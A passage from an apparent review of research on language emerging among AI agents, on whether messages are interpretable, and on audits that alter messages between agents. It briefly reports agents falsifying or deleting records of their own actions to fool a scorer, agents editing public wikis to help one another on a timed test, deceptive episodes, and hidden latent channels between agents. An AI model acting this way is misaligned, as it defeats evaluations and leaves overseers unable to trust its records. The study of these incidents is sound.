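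As the board grew, agents also needed to know whether a message was genuine. Some encountered impersonators and began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature helps a reader establish who sent a message, but the sender can still be wrong, as many agents were when they believed in a "causal" scorer.

### Forums on Moltbook

Moltbook lets researchers study language in a much larger population of agents, with forums, votes and comment threads like those on Reddit, but the agents don't always act independently. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to separate autonomous activity from human prompting, because agents left alone post at regular intervals and human instructions disrupt that rhythm. Li found that people had driven the great majority of the platform's viral stories, including those about agents founding religions.

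*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses "crustafarian" as an example of a word that spread widely. The word refers to followers of a religion on the platform and was adopted by more than 521 agents in over 80 forums. Lin and colleagues credit agents with founding the religion, but if people were behind it, the word is evidence of how agents pick up terms and much weaker evidence of how they invent them.

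Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, asked whether forums develop their own vocabularies. They studied 42 forums and compared how often each pair of forums used the 10,000 most common words. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of word frequencies, $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, as in the earlier sections. The score is zero if both forums use every word equally often, and it is higher when it is easier to tell from a single word which forum it came from. During the study, the average score over all pairs rose from 0.39 to 0.52, and the score rose for 816 of the 861 pairs.

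However, forums can diverge on this measure without any word becoming harder to understand. Suppose half of all words in two forums are "agent", and the other half are "wallet" in one forum and "poem" in the other. The entropy of each forum is 1 bit and the entropy of the mixture is 1.5 bits, so the divergence is 0.5. Any English speaker could still read both forums, because they differ only in topic. The result therefore shows that Moltbook's forums specialised, but not that they developed dialects.

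Li and colleagues also looked at why forums became distinctive, and concluded that forums sort agents by language instead of changing how agents write. Newcomers' first posts were already closer to the language of the forum they joined than to that of other forums, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. Agents that stayed for a long time didn't move closer to their forum's language. Posts closer to a forum's typical language also tended to score better in votes.

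Lin and colleagues studied whether the meanings of words become stable by comparing eight weeks of Moltbook with Reddit and PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. They represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They recalculated these lists for successive periods and measured how much each word's list changed and how many of the 25 words with the most similar lists stayed the same.

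| | Moltbook | Reddit | PTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average movement between periods | 0.226 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| Overlap between sets of neighbours | 0.268 | 0.384 | 0.332 |
| Approximate number of neighbours kept, out of 25 | 11 | 14 | 12 |

(The periods are weeks on Moltbook and Reddit and months on PTT. The last row converts the overlap scores, which divide the neighbours in common by all the neighbours in either set.)

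Word meanings shifted about twice as much on Moltbook as on the human forums. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because Moltbook's agents don't carry what they learn in one conversation into the next, so each post starts again from the model's original training. Agents in such a community could keep using a word without coming to agree more closely on its meaning.

Some of the extra movement may be noise. When the researchers shuffled text between weeks, which removes any real change over time, Moltbook's words still moved more than usual. This suggests that word usage on Moltbook is more varied at any moment, as well as less stable over time. Words that appear in varied contexts will seem to drift even if nobody's understanding of them has changed.

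Lin and colleagues also tested whether the amount a word moves in one week helps to predict how much it moves in the next, as it should if a community's conventions constrain its words. The correlation was 0.62 on PTT, 0.31 on Reddit, and between 0.17 and 0.19 on Moltbook and another agent platform. But Moltbook was brand new, while the Reddit forums had existed for years, so the researchers also looked at the first eight weeks of a young Reddit forum about programming with AI. Its correlation was only 0.08, lower than Moltbook's, though they emphasise that it was statistically significant and Moltbook's was not. The young forum's correlation rose to 0.22 over 15 weeks, so age could still explain most of the difference between Moltbook and the established forums.

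Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, measured change in Moltbook's feed as a whole over two months by comparing posts up to two hours old with older ones. The feed's average content lost much of its similarity to earlier content within several hours, though a weaker similarity lasted longer. Several other apparent patterns disappeared when she ran controls. Her method tracks what agents are writing about and can't distinguish a change of subject from a change in what words mean. But it does show that the context of a Moltbook post goes out of date quickly, so an outsider who reads the post a day later will find a rather different feed around it.

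### How far copying can explain a convention

Agents might share an expression because it is useful or because they keep seeing it. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) separates these possibilities better than most studies because it had an unusually complete record. In May and June 2026, AI agents in another OpenAI evaluation discovered that they could edit some small German wikis, and used them to leave each other help with a timed test. The agents typically lasted a couple of hours and remembered nothing afterwards. The wikis' logs preserve what each agent wrote and what it could have read beforehand.

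De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 cases in which two forms competed to do the same job. For example, agents called the fourth round of a task "R4" or "#4", and wrote "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed". The probability that an agent chose form $A$ was close to

$$P(A \mid \rho) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of form $A$ among the uses already on the page. The constants $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ represent the model's own habits, since they give the chance that an agent writes a form even if the page contains only the other one.

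For names that agents had coined on the wiki, the two constants added up to 0.09 on average. For habits such as capitalisation and number formats, they added up to 0.28. If we split each total equally between the two constants, an agent that saw form $A$ in 80% of cases would use it with probability $0.045 + 0.91 \times 0.8 = 0.77$ for a coined name, and $0.14 + 0.72 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ for a habit. Agents used each form nearly in proportion to how often they saw it, and they copied coined names most closely because they had no habits of their own for them.

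When the page an agent was editing and the wiki's recent edits favoured different forms, the agent followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, each page became fairly consistent, but pages differed from one another. A reader who wanted a glossary would do better to compile one for each page than one for the whole wiki.

The agents' usernames show how a word can spread without its usual meaning. Agents built names from pieces such as "Scout", "Helper" and "Research", and new arrivals used each piece about as often as it appeared in the names they could see. "Feb" became popular on 18 June, and 96 agents put "Sep" in their names, but these pieces probably didn't refer to dates. A simple simulation, in which newcomers copied 93% of their name pieces from recent names and made up the rest, produced 252 different pieces, close to the 256 that the real agents used.

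Copying explains which form becomes standard, but it doesn't show that the form is meaningless. "R4" and "#4" both mean the fourth round, and a newcomer needs to know that to use the page. De Marzo and colleagues point out that copying made the population useful by giving newly started agents a common vocabulary they could read. The finding does weaken raw counts as evidence of meaning. If each use of "ledger remembers who" makes the next one more likely, nearly 5,000 uses show that agents saw the phrase constantly. They could have kept repeating it after it stopped conveying anything, and SmarterArticles describes it as having become more of a stamp than a sentence.

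The evidence that a word has meaning is better when something depends on which word is chosen. An agent that calls a featureless object "red" in a guessing game needs others to connect the word with that object, and CLEAN_NULL determines what a tool reports. Agents may well have learned both uses by copying, as people learn most of their vocabulary, but they copied the word's connection to something else along with the word.

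Copying is another possible explanation for what Li and colleagues found on Moltbook. Agents there write from fixed instructions and whatever thread they are shown. An agent that reads some of a forum before posting may copy its style in the first post, even if it would have copied a different forum just as readily. Its later posts would then show no gradual convergence, because the first post already matched the forum and the agent remembered none of it. To distinguish copying from sorting, researchers would need to know at least what each agent could see before it posted, which De Marzo and colleagues could reconstruct for the wikis.

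A population that copies like this is easy to mislead. De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first, or while the others are quiet, can set a convention for everyone who comes later, even without access to the models. Coined terms are the easiest to plant, and agents that adopt a term can also adopt the claim it implies, as happened with "causal" on the message board.

### The "secret language" headlines

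Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is typical of how the press covered *Emergence World 2*. The headline on Fernández de Lis's article went further by giving the agents a motive, to shut humans out. Similar stories appeared in 2017, after Facebook researchers let two negotiating programs learn from each other and their messages drifted away from normal English. The researchers changed the training because they wanted the programs to sound human, but the press, as SmarterArticles recounts, described engineers shutting down a dangerous AI.

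Little evidence suggests that the Emergence agents were keeping secrets. Baronchelli notes that the study does not show them deliberately hiding their conversations. Fernández de Lis's article also mentions episodes of deliberate deception during the experiment, but an agent can lie in plain English, so these episodes don't show that the unusual expressions served to deceive. On the German wikis, agents adopted a shared vocabulary on public pages so that strangers would understand them.

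The secrecy reading is hardest to dismiss in the Hugging Face incident, because those agents did want to conceal something. They researched ways to falsify or delete the records of their actions, and METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But they were trying to fool the scorer by changing the records. Their known vocabulary would have been a poor way to hide this, since words like "poisoned" and VETO sound more alarming to an outsider than a neutral code would.

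Calling these expressions a "language" is also an exaggeration, since they sit inside English sentences and mostly reuse English words. Baronchelli observes that some became patterns for making new ones. For example, agents in one town called independent reviewers "cold hands", which is easier to understand once you know "cold read". That is some evidence of productivity, but slang is productive in the same way, and nobody has reported new grammar from these towns like the word-building rules in GlossoGen.

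SmarterArticles proposes that the agents were compressing their messages instead. That would explain "clean null", which replaces a longer explanation, but not a Claude agent's description of a document that had passed three independent reviews as "a paper that ate three cold hands". "A paper that passed three independent reviews" has the same number of words and is easier to understand. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang at King's College London, compared the transcripts to *Finnegans Wake*, which isn't known for being concise. Language models may simply tend to produce such metaphors, and copying could then turn one agent's metaphor into a local habit.

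The researchers couldn't interpret a few expressions, including "mouthless action-change" and "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". SmarterArticles argues that a reader can recover the parts of the second one. Demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset, and to ghost someone is to stop replying to them. But knowing the parts doesn't reveal what the "valve" is or what it controls. Baronchelli says some messages used technical jargon without a clear referent. Such messages may have no definite meaning for people or other agents to recover. If "valve" did mean something to the town's agents, they should have reacted to it consistently, for instance by building the mechanism or arguing about its details. If they only praised and repeated it, the researchers may have understood the message as well as any agent did.

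## Messages written for people: can a reader understand them?

The opacity ratings from the simulated towns are hard to interpret because the published accounts omit how much context the reviewers had. Researchers who evaluate chatbots and automatic summaries face a similar problem, and some specify exactly what readers may see before they judge whether a text makes sense.

### Interpretable first, supported second

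In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) introduced Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework for testing whether a source document supports what a model wrote. The first step is to judge whether readers can interpret the model's statement, because they can't check it against a source until they know what it states.

The simplest case is a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time is specified. Rashkin and colleagues give these examples:

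- "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is a standalone proposition.
- "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is one too, because the date of the statement is all the reader needs.
- "He was 25 years old" isn't, because the reader doesn't know who "he" is.
- "George Harrison was 25 years old" isn't either, because it leaves out when.

Most replies in a conversation aren't standalone. If someone has just asked how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, "he was 25 years old" is a perfectly good answer. The framework deals with this through explicatures. An explicature is a paraphrase that has the same truth conditions as the original sentence but makes sense without the conversation. For a sentence $s$ in a context $c$ (the earlier conversation plus the time), Rashkin and colleagues write it as $E(c, s)$. If the meaning is unclear,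 $E(c, s)$ is null. A sentence then counts as AIS if:

1. the system supplies some part $P$ of a source along with the sentence;
2. the sentence is interpretable in its context, so $E(c, s)$ isn't null;
3. the explicature is a standalone proposition, which rules out questions;
4. a generic hearer would agree that "according to $P$, $E(c, s)$".

The reply "it was 25" fails the second condition, since "it" is an odd way to refer to Harrison and 25 could mean many things. "He was 25 years old" passes all four if the source gives his date of birth and the album's release date, even though the reader has to subtract one from the other.

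This narrow notion of context models two strangers who share only a text channel, a conversation and a date. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that richer settings may need a fuller definition. Communication between two agents with weeks of shared history would be one such setting.

Annotators first see the model's output and any earlier conversation, and answer yes or no to whether they can interpret all of the information. They see the source only if they answer yes, and then judge whether it supports everything in the output. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first. People are used to cooperating with whoever is talking to them, so they tend to forgive an unclear text, especially when they can use the source to fill the gaps.

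### What the annotators found

Nine trained annotators did the ratings, with five judging each item. The systems are old, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest:

| Text | Interpretable | Supported, if interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Chat replies, small model without training on the task | 43% | 83% |
| Same model, trained without the source | 58% | 25% |
| Same model, trained with the source | 99% | 88% |
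| News summaries copied from the article | 90% | 99% |
| News summaries in the model's own words | 90% | 87% |
| News summaries by journalists | 86% | 54% |

The journalists' low scores show how much the judgement depends on the reader. Their summaries were originally printed as highlights alongside the article, and some relied on a headline, a picture or what sports fans already know. Annotators rejected one about a football club's 42-year-old kit man who "kept a clean sheet", though regular readers of the sports pages might have followed it easily.

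Pairs of annotators agreed 96% of the time on whether chat replies were interpretable, and 80% of the time for summaries. Two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, also rated 50 chat replies and 50 summaries. On summaries, the annotators agreed with these experts only 60% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The experts were stricter. For example, annotators accepted a summary in which a Dr Alex Russell explains that anyone can improve their "tasting skills" in four hours. The experts rejected it, presumably because it leaves out what he tastes.

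A reader who answers yes to "is this interpretable to you?" may therefore mean only that nothing seemed odd. Asking readers to write out the explicature would take longer but show what they understood.

### Making a sentence stand alone

Decontextualization means rewriting a sentence so that readers can understand it without the surrounding text. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) requires the new sentence to be interpretable with no preceding text and to have the same truth conditions as the original had in context. One example comes from a Wikipedia article about Croatia at the FIFA World Cup: "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final." A reader who sees only this sentence can't tell which team or competition it refers to.

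1. **The pronoun.** The preceding sentences are about the Croatia national football team, so "their" becomes "the Croatia national football team's".
2. **The comparison.** "Best" compares this result with others, but the sentence doesn't specify which. The article is about the World Cup, so the rewriter adds "in the FIFA World Cup", which also identifies the final.
3. **The date.** "Thus far" means up to the time of writing. Choi and colleagues leave it alone, because they assume that the new sentence keeps the original's time, place and culture. Someone who reads an old log can't assume this. The article lists tournaments up to 2018, so the rewriter can put "as of the 2018 tournament".

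The result is "As of the 2018 tournament, the Croatia national football team's best result in the FIFA World Cup was reaching the 2018 final."

The definition covers what would make a sentence true or false, and deliberately leaves out what the sentence implies. In the first section's example, someone answers a lunch invitation with "I have a one o'clock class I'm not prepared for." A correct rewrite would name the speaker and the day, but it needn't reveal that the speaker was turning down lunch. If an agent declines a task this indirectly, an auditor could read a correctly decontextualized message and still miss the refusal.

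In the training data, 31% of the Wikipedia sentences stood alone, 60% needed edits to do so, and 9% depended too much on the text around them. Wikipedia is unusually easy because its authors write for strangers. A pilot study found news and fiction harder, and Choi and colleagues expect social media to be difficult because posts depend on complex and specific social situations. Agents' message boards are probably more like social media than an encyclopedia.

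Crowdworkers agreed 85% of the time on whether a sentence could be rewritten at all, but they would have agreed often by chance. In the evaluation data, 12% of sentences were impossible to rewrite, and two people who gave that label at random to 12% of sentences would agree 79% of the time ($0.88^2 + 0.12^2$). When two of the study's authors checked 100 examples, they judged 78.5% of the human rewrites to be correct and complete, compared with 67.5% of those by the best model of the time.

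### Too little context or too much

Added context can also make a claim harder to verify. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) studies systems that break a model's answer into small claims and check each one against documents. Suppose an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson includes the claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, a document about another Ann Jansson could appear to confirm it. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her date of birth and club as well makes the claim harder to verify, because a document about the right person may not mention them.

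Gunjal and Durrett therefore want a "molecular fact" to be specific enough to have the intended meaning by itself and to add as little as possible to the original claim. They define the second criterion by the number of documents that support the claim. Among the versions that are specific enough, the best is the version $m$ with the largest $|\mathcal{E}(m)|$, where $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support $m$.

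They compared their method with two others on biographies of people who share a name. The table shows how often, across 726 claims, an automatic checker reached the right verdict using the right person's document. It also shows how 25 of the rewritten claims were classified in a human evaluation.

| Method | Right verdict | Just enough context | Too much | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 69% | – | – | – |
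| Simple request to add context | 76% | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| SAFE, a cautious existing method | 73% | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Molecular facts | 75% | 13 | 6 | 6 |

Molecular facts had the best balance, but the sample was only 25 claims, and the simple request led to slightly more correct verdicts even though it often added too much. The harm from overloading depends on what someone does with the verdict. If a checker rejects "the compilation album was released in 2018", someone correcting the text can't tell whether the date was wrong or the album wasn't a compilation. In a separate test, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims had this problem, depending on the method.

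### Sentences that can't be resolved, and sentences that only look clear

Sometimes the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, and any rewrite would be a guess. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a system called Claimify that tries to identify such cases. One example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." This could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. If the reader knows from the context that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, the second reading is the natural one. If the context is only that both companies are "environmental pioneers", the reader can't tell which reading is right.

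Claimify interprets an ambiguous sentence only if a group of readers would probably agree on the interpretation. Otherwise, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if part of the sentence is clear. It rejected a sentence about what might happen "as early as 10 years from now" partly because the context didn't give the current year. When it adds information inferred from context, it can put the addition in square brackets so that readers can see which words the original writer didn't use.

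However, the system uses a language model to predict whether a group of readers would agree, rather than having real readers vote. Metropolitansky and Larson leave it to future work to measure how accurately the system detects ambiguity.

They also argue that people are poor judges of whether a claim has enough context. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but Smith was speaking on a podcast about electric vehicles and might oppose regulation of healthcare. A fact-checker who found that he did would wrongly mark the claim as false. Conversely, "the court" that halted the Florida recount sounds incomplete, but it can only be the US Supreme Court.

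They instead test whether the missing context matters. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on each version separately, and compare the verdicts. In one of two search set-ups, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12% to 13% of those from three other methods. In a further 8% of Claimify's claims, both versions had support, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the full one. For example, that evidence might be about a different person with the same surname.

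A reader can be sure of a wrong interpretation of the John Smith claim, because nothing in it hints that anything is missing. Such a reader would say yes if asked whether they understood it, as METR's investigators would have when they first saw the name "PHASEONE". Neither AIS nor Claimify's evaluation records how sure readers are of their interpretation, so neither can distinguish a confident misreading from a correct reading. A test could do this by asking readers what the message means and how certain they are, then comparing their answers with what the sender meant.

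### Judging answers to incomplete questions

Missing context also affects people who rate a model's answers. The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure, which a rater usually doesn't know. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 queries from five sets that researchers use to compare models. About 18% lacked essential information and 19% asked for a subjective opinion, but only 2% had several distinct meanings.

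The researchers generated follow-up questions and answers for 1,881 of the queries ("Do you have hypertension?" "Yes") and used these as context. Raters compared answers from two models in three arrangements, in which nobody had the context, only the raters had it, or the raters and the models both had it. These are the shares of comparisons that each model won in one of the three pairs tested, with ties making up the rest:

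| Who had the context | Human raters: GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model raters: GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Raters only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Raters and models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can reverse a ranking. Giving the context only to the raters changed the winner in all three pairs when the raters were models, but in none when they were human. The human rankings reversed only when the models writing the answers also had the context, and then in two of the three pairs. Those models were writing different answers with the context, so the reversal may mean that one model used it better, not that raters had misjudged the earlier answers.

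Context also raised agreement among raters. Agreement among model raters rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, with every increase statistically significant. Among human raters it rose by 3 to 9 points, from 66–71% to 71–76%, but only the largest increase was significant. The score is the share of three raters who chose the most popular option, so even random choices would score high. Three people picking at random would average 63% if they used "first", "second" and "tie" equally, and 75% if they never chose a tie. Even with context, the human raters may therefore have agreed little more than they would by chance. Agreement was higher (77% to 83%) when one answer satisfied more of the follow-up requirements than the other, which gave raters a definite basis for judging.

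### Do models notice ambiguity and ask?

An AI model reading a person's message can often ask what the person meant. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the question to answer, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

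The gap is real but probably smaller than measured. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their apparent success at recognizing ambiguity came from a general tendency to use that label. In the other test, the models were told to answer the question directly, which discourages asking for clarification.

Current models ask more often, but still not often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions asked by all the models, only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. On information-finding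 tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases. Asking on these tasks was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five.

Counting questions is therefore a poor way to measure whether a model has noticed what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026), which removes details from tasks, gives two examples that both count as requests for clarification. In one, an agent asked which company's transactions to identify, where to write the output and what format to use. In the other, an agent wrote only "No concrete goal Please specify".

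Training can help with both when to ask and what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's response helps. If $q$ is the query, $r$ the response and $a$ the correct answer, the gain is essentially

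$$\log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q)$$

with both probabilities coming from a fixed reference model. If the response raises the probability of the correct answer from a quarter to a half, the question has gained one bit. A separate reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous in the first place, so the model also learns when to answer straight away. Another trained agent, *CLEAT* (2026), asked about 85.6% of underspecified instructions on a standard test and was right about whether to ask 84% of the time across vague and clear instructions.

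An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies research agents' replies and treats this as a separate category from asking and from showing no sign of having noticed. The assumption may be wrong, but stating it gives the user a chance to spot the misunderstanding.

### A language that people and models built together

A game with known targets can test understanding directly, because researchers can see whether the reader picked the right object. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) added people to the group's earlier work on language models and artificial languages. It compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of models (Llama 3 70B) and 15 mixed pairs. The players began with made-up words for 15 of 27 pictures, which varied in shape, colour and number. They then took turns naming a picture for their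 partner to pick out of four.

People found the original words hard to learn and could reproduce only about 10% of them. They quickly replaced most with their own, such as "pufepufe" for two green shapes. Pairs of people were right 52% of the time in the first round and 80% in the fourth. Mixed pairs of a person and an AI reached about 66%, well above the 25% expected from guessing but below the other two groups. All the human players were told that their partner was a person, and 9 of the 15 in mixed pairs believed it.

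Pairs of models often used one word for several pictures. When they named all 27 pictures at the end, only 62% of their words were distinct, compared with 84% for pairs of people. If all the pictures are equally common and a player has one word for each, this percentage equals the target certainty. An outsider who knew a model's vocabulary but couldn't see the options would then be right at most 62% of the time.

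When a model's partner was a person, the vocabulary became more like that of two people. The words were shorter and more varied, fewer of them had several meanings, and the order of their parts was less fixed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this as a sign that the models adapted to people's preferences more than people adapted to the models'. But the mixed pairs communicated least successfully, so a person and a model don't necessarily communicate well with a vocabulary that looks more human. The experiment didn't test whether a newcomer could understand the finished languages.

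## Audits that alter a message and watch the receiver

An auditor who cannot read a message can still test whether the AI agent receiving it relies on it. In this test, called a message intervention, the auditor alters only the message and checks whether the receiver's answer changes. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) say that the receiver's context, weights, prompt and method of generating text must stay fixed, along with everything the system does afterwards. Information from the sender must also change only through the message.

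Lowe and colleagues tested for positive listening this way, but their agents had so few symbols that the researchers could try every possible message. An auditor of language models can't try every possible paragraph, so they have to choose a few replacements, and the choice affects what the result means.

A receiver may make its decision before it writes an explanation, so reading the explanation, though easier, may not replace this kind of audit. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model debate multiple-choice questions. Right after agents read the others' messages, the researchers made them answer before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B went on to change its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered without seeing anyone else's messages.

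### Why an audit needs two comparisons

Removing the message shows whether receiving one affects the receiver's answer. But a receiver might change its answer just because it gets another attempt. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this by giving receivers the same number of attempts with and without a message. On a test of writing database queries, gpt-4o-mini abandoned 17 correct answers when it saw the message and 2 when it didn't.

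The extra text might also affect the receiver regardless of its content. To test this, the auditor can substitute a message that the same sender wrote about another case, so that the format and style are similar but the content is wrong. If the receiver does equally well with it, the specific content of the original message can't be what helped.

This second comparison isn't enough by itself either. Suppose a receiver is right 80% of the time with the proper message and 50% of the time with one from another case. If it is also right 50% of the time with no message, the proper message raises accuracy by 30 percentage points. If it is right 80% of the time with no message, the proper message adds nothing and the substitute misleads the receiver.

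The auditor also has to keep the message's source label the same. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the label from the content by presenting meaningless text as a message from the partner, and the partner's real words as the agent's own. Batra and colleagues found that identical text had a substantially different effect when they attributed it to the receiver instead of another agent. Gong and colleagues found no detectable difference between labeling a message as a teammate's and labeling it as unverified tool output. These results are compatible because both of Gong and colleagues' labels attribute the text to a source outside the receiver.

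### Messages that contain no words

Some agents exchange latent messages, which consist of numbers from inside the sender's model. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, surveys these systems and describes three main kinds of message:

- An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the model.
- A hidden state is the list of numbers for that token after one of the model's layers has processed it, so it also reflects the surrounding text.
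- A key-value cache holds the numbers that the model's attention mechanism uses to look back at earlier text. A receiver given the sender's cache can continue as if it had read the same text.

Agents that share these numbers can avoid writing a message out and reading it back in, a step that takes computation and may lose alternatives the sender was considering. Liu compares the 15 to 17 bits that one token can convey with a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits for one hidden state. This capacity is an upper limit, and the receiver may use very little of it. An auditor can check how much it uses by swapping the numbers between cases, as with text.

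In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of audit on models that write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. Each message was four lists of 128 numbers. In one test, two agents each held one of the two facts that support the answer to a science question. The receiver was right 72.6% of the time with no message, 80.8% with the proper message and 46.8% with a message from another question. The proper message therefore raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Accuracy was 34 points higher with the proper message than with the wrong one, but about 26 of those points came from the harm the wrong message did.

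They also tried changing a single fact on the sender's side. In a simpler lookup task, the receiver changed its answer in 89% of cases and gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 73%. This is better evidence of content, because it identifies a fact that the message conveys. (The researchers trained the channel separately for each task, so the agents didn't invent this code themselves.)

Whether the content matters depends on whether the receiver needs it. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, audited LatentMAS, a published system in which one agent passes its whole cache to the next. In one test, only the sender saw a made-up list of four names and their code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

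| Cache that the receiver got | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The proper one | 100% |
| One from a list that couldn't answer the question | 24% |
| One from another case | 11% |
| All zeros | 2% |

The receiver scored about 25% with the irrelevant list, which is what guessing would give. It did much worse with a cache from another case because it followed that cache, giving the other case's answer 64% of the time. The zeros probably disrupted the model's processing as well as removing information.

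On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the questions alone, giving it the cache from a different question made almost no difference. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered accuracy by only 0.4. A developer who tested only the zeros might have concluded that the sender's ideas raised accuracy by nearly 15 points.

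### Independent-Communicate-Revise

A message can help receivers that would have been wrong and harm receivers that would have been right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, designed a procedure called Independent-Communicate-Revise to measure these effects separately:

1. Three copies of a model answer each question independently. The researchers save each copy's reasoning, answer and internal states, and reuse them in every comparison.
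2. They form all six ordered pairs of sender and receiver, and build a message from the sender's saved record. It may contain only the answer, the full written reasoning, or a latent message.
3. The receiver gets the question, its own earlier reasoning and answer, and the message, and decides whether to revise. In a control condition, it gets the same chance to revise but no message.
4. The researchers group the results by whether the sender and receiver were right to begin with. Every pair starts from the saved answers, so a revision in one pair can't affect another.

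Let $b_R$ and $b_S$ be 1 if the receiver and sender were right at first and 0 if they were wrong, and let $b'_R$ record whether the receiver's revised answer is right. The correction rate covers wrong receivers paired with right senders, and the preservation rate covers right receivers paired with wrong senders:

$$\text{CR} = P(b'_R = 1 \mid b_R = 0,\, b_S = 1) \qquad \text{PR} = P(b'_R = 1 \mid b_R = 1,\, b_S = 0)$$

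Selectivity is the average of the two:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\text{CR} + \text{PR}}{2}$$

A receiver that never changes its answer has a correction rate of 0 and a preservation rate of 1, and one that always copies the sender has the reverse. Both have a selectivity of 0.5, so selectivity is informative only alongside the two rates.

These are the MedQA results for Qwen3-4B, with 116 pairs behind each correction rate and each preservation rate:

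| Message | Correction | Preservation | Selectivity | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 98% | 53% | 70.3% |
| Answer only | 39% | 80% | 59% | Not estimated |
| Full reasoning | 80% | 42% | 61% | 70.9% |
| Hidden states (StateBridge) | 54% | 72% | 63% | 71.1% |
| Cache (LatentMAS) | 70% | 33% | 51% | 69.9% |

Compared with sending answers alone, sending full reasoning corrected 48 more wrong receivers and misled 44 more right ones. It made receivers much more likely to change their answers, but barely better at choosing when to. All 67 receivers that lost a right answer after reading the full reasoning switched to the sender's wrong answer. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and tests. Messages overturned 11% of the answers that receivers could get right alone, and in 77 of the 82 cases the researchers audited, the receiver's new answer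 was the same wrong answer as the sender's.

Overall accuracy hides this because it averages over all pairs:

$$\text{accuracy} = w_{01}\,\text{CR} + w_{10}\,\text{PR} + w_{00}\,\text{SR} + w_{11}\,\text{SCR}$$

Each $w$ is the share of pairs with a given starting state (receiver first, then sender). SR is the share of receivers that end up right when both agents started wrong, and SCR is the share that stay right when both started right. On MedQA, only 232 of the 1,800 pairs had one agent right and the other wrong at the start, and gains and losses among those nearly cancelled out. Across the 720 pairs from questions that at least one copy got wrong, receivers with the full reasoning were right in 86 cases where receivers without a message were wrong, and the reverse was true in 75.

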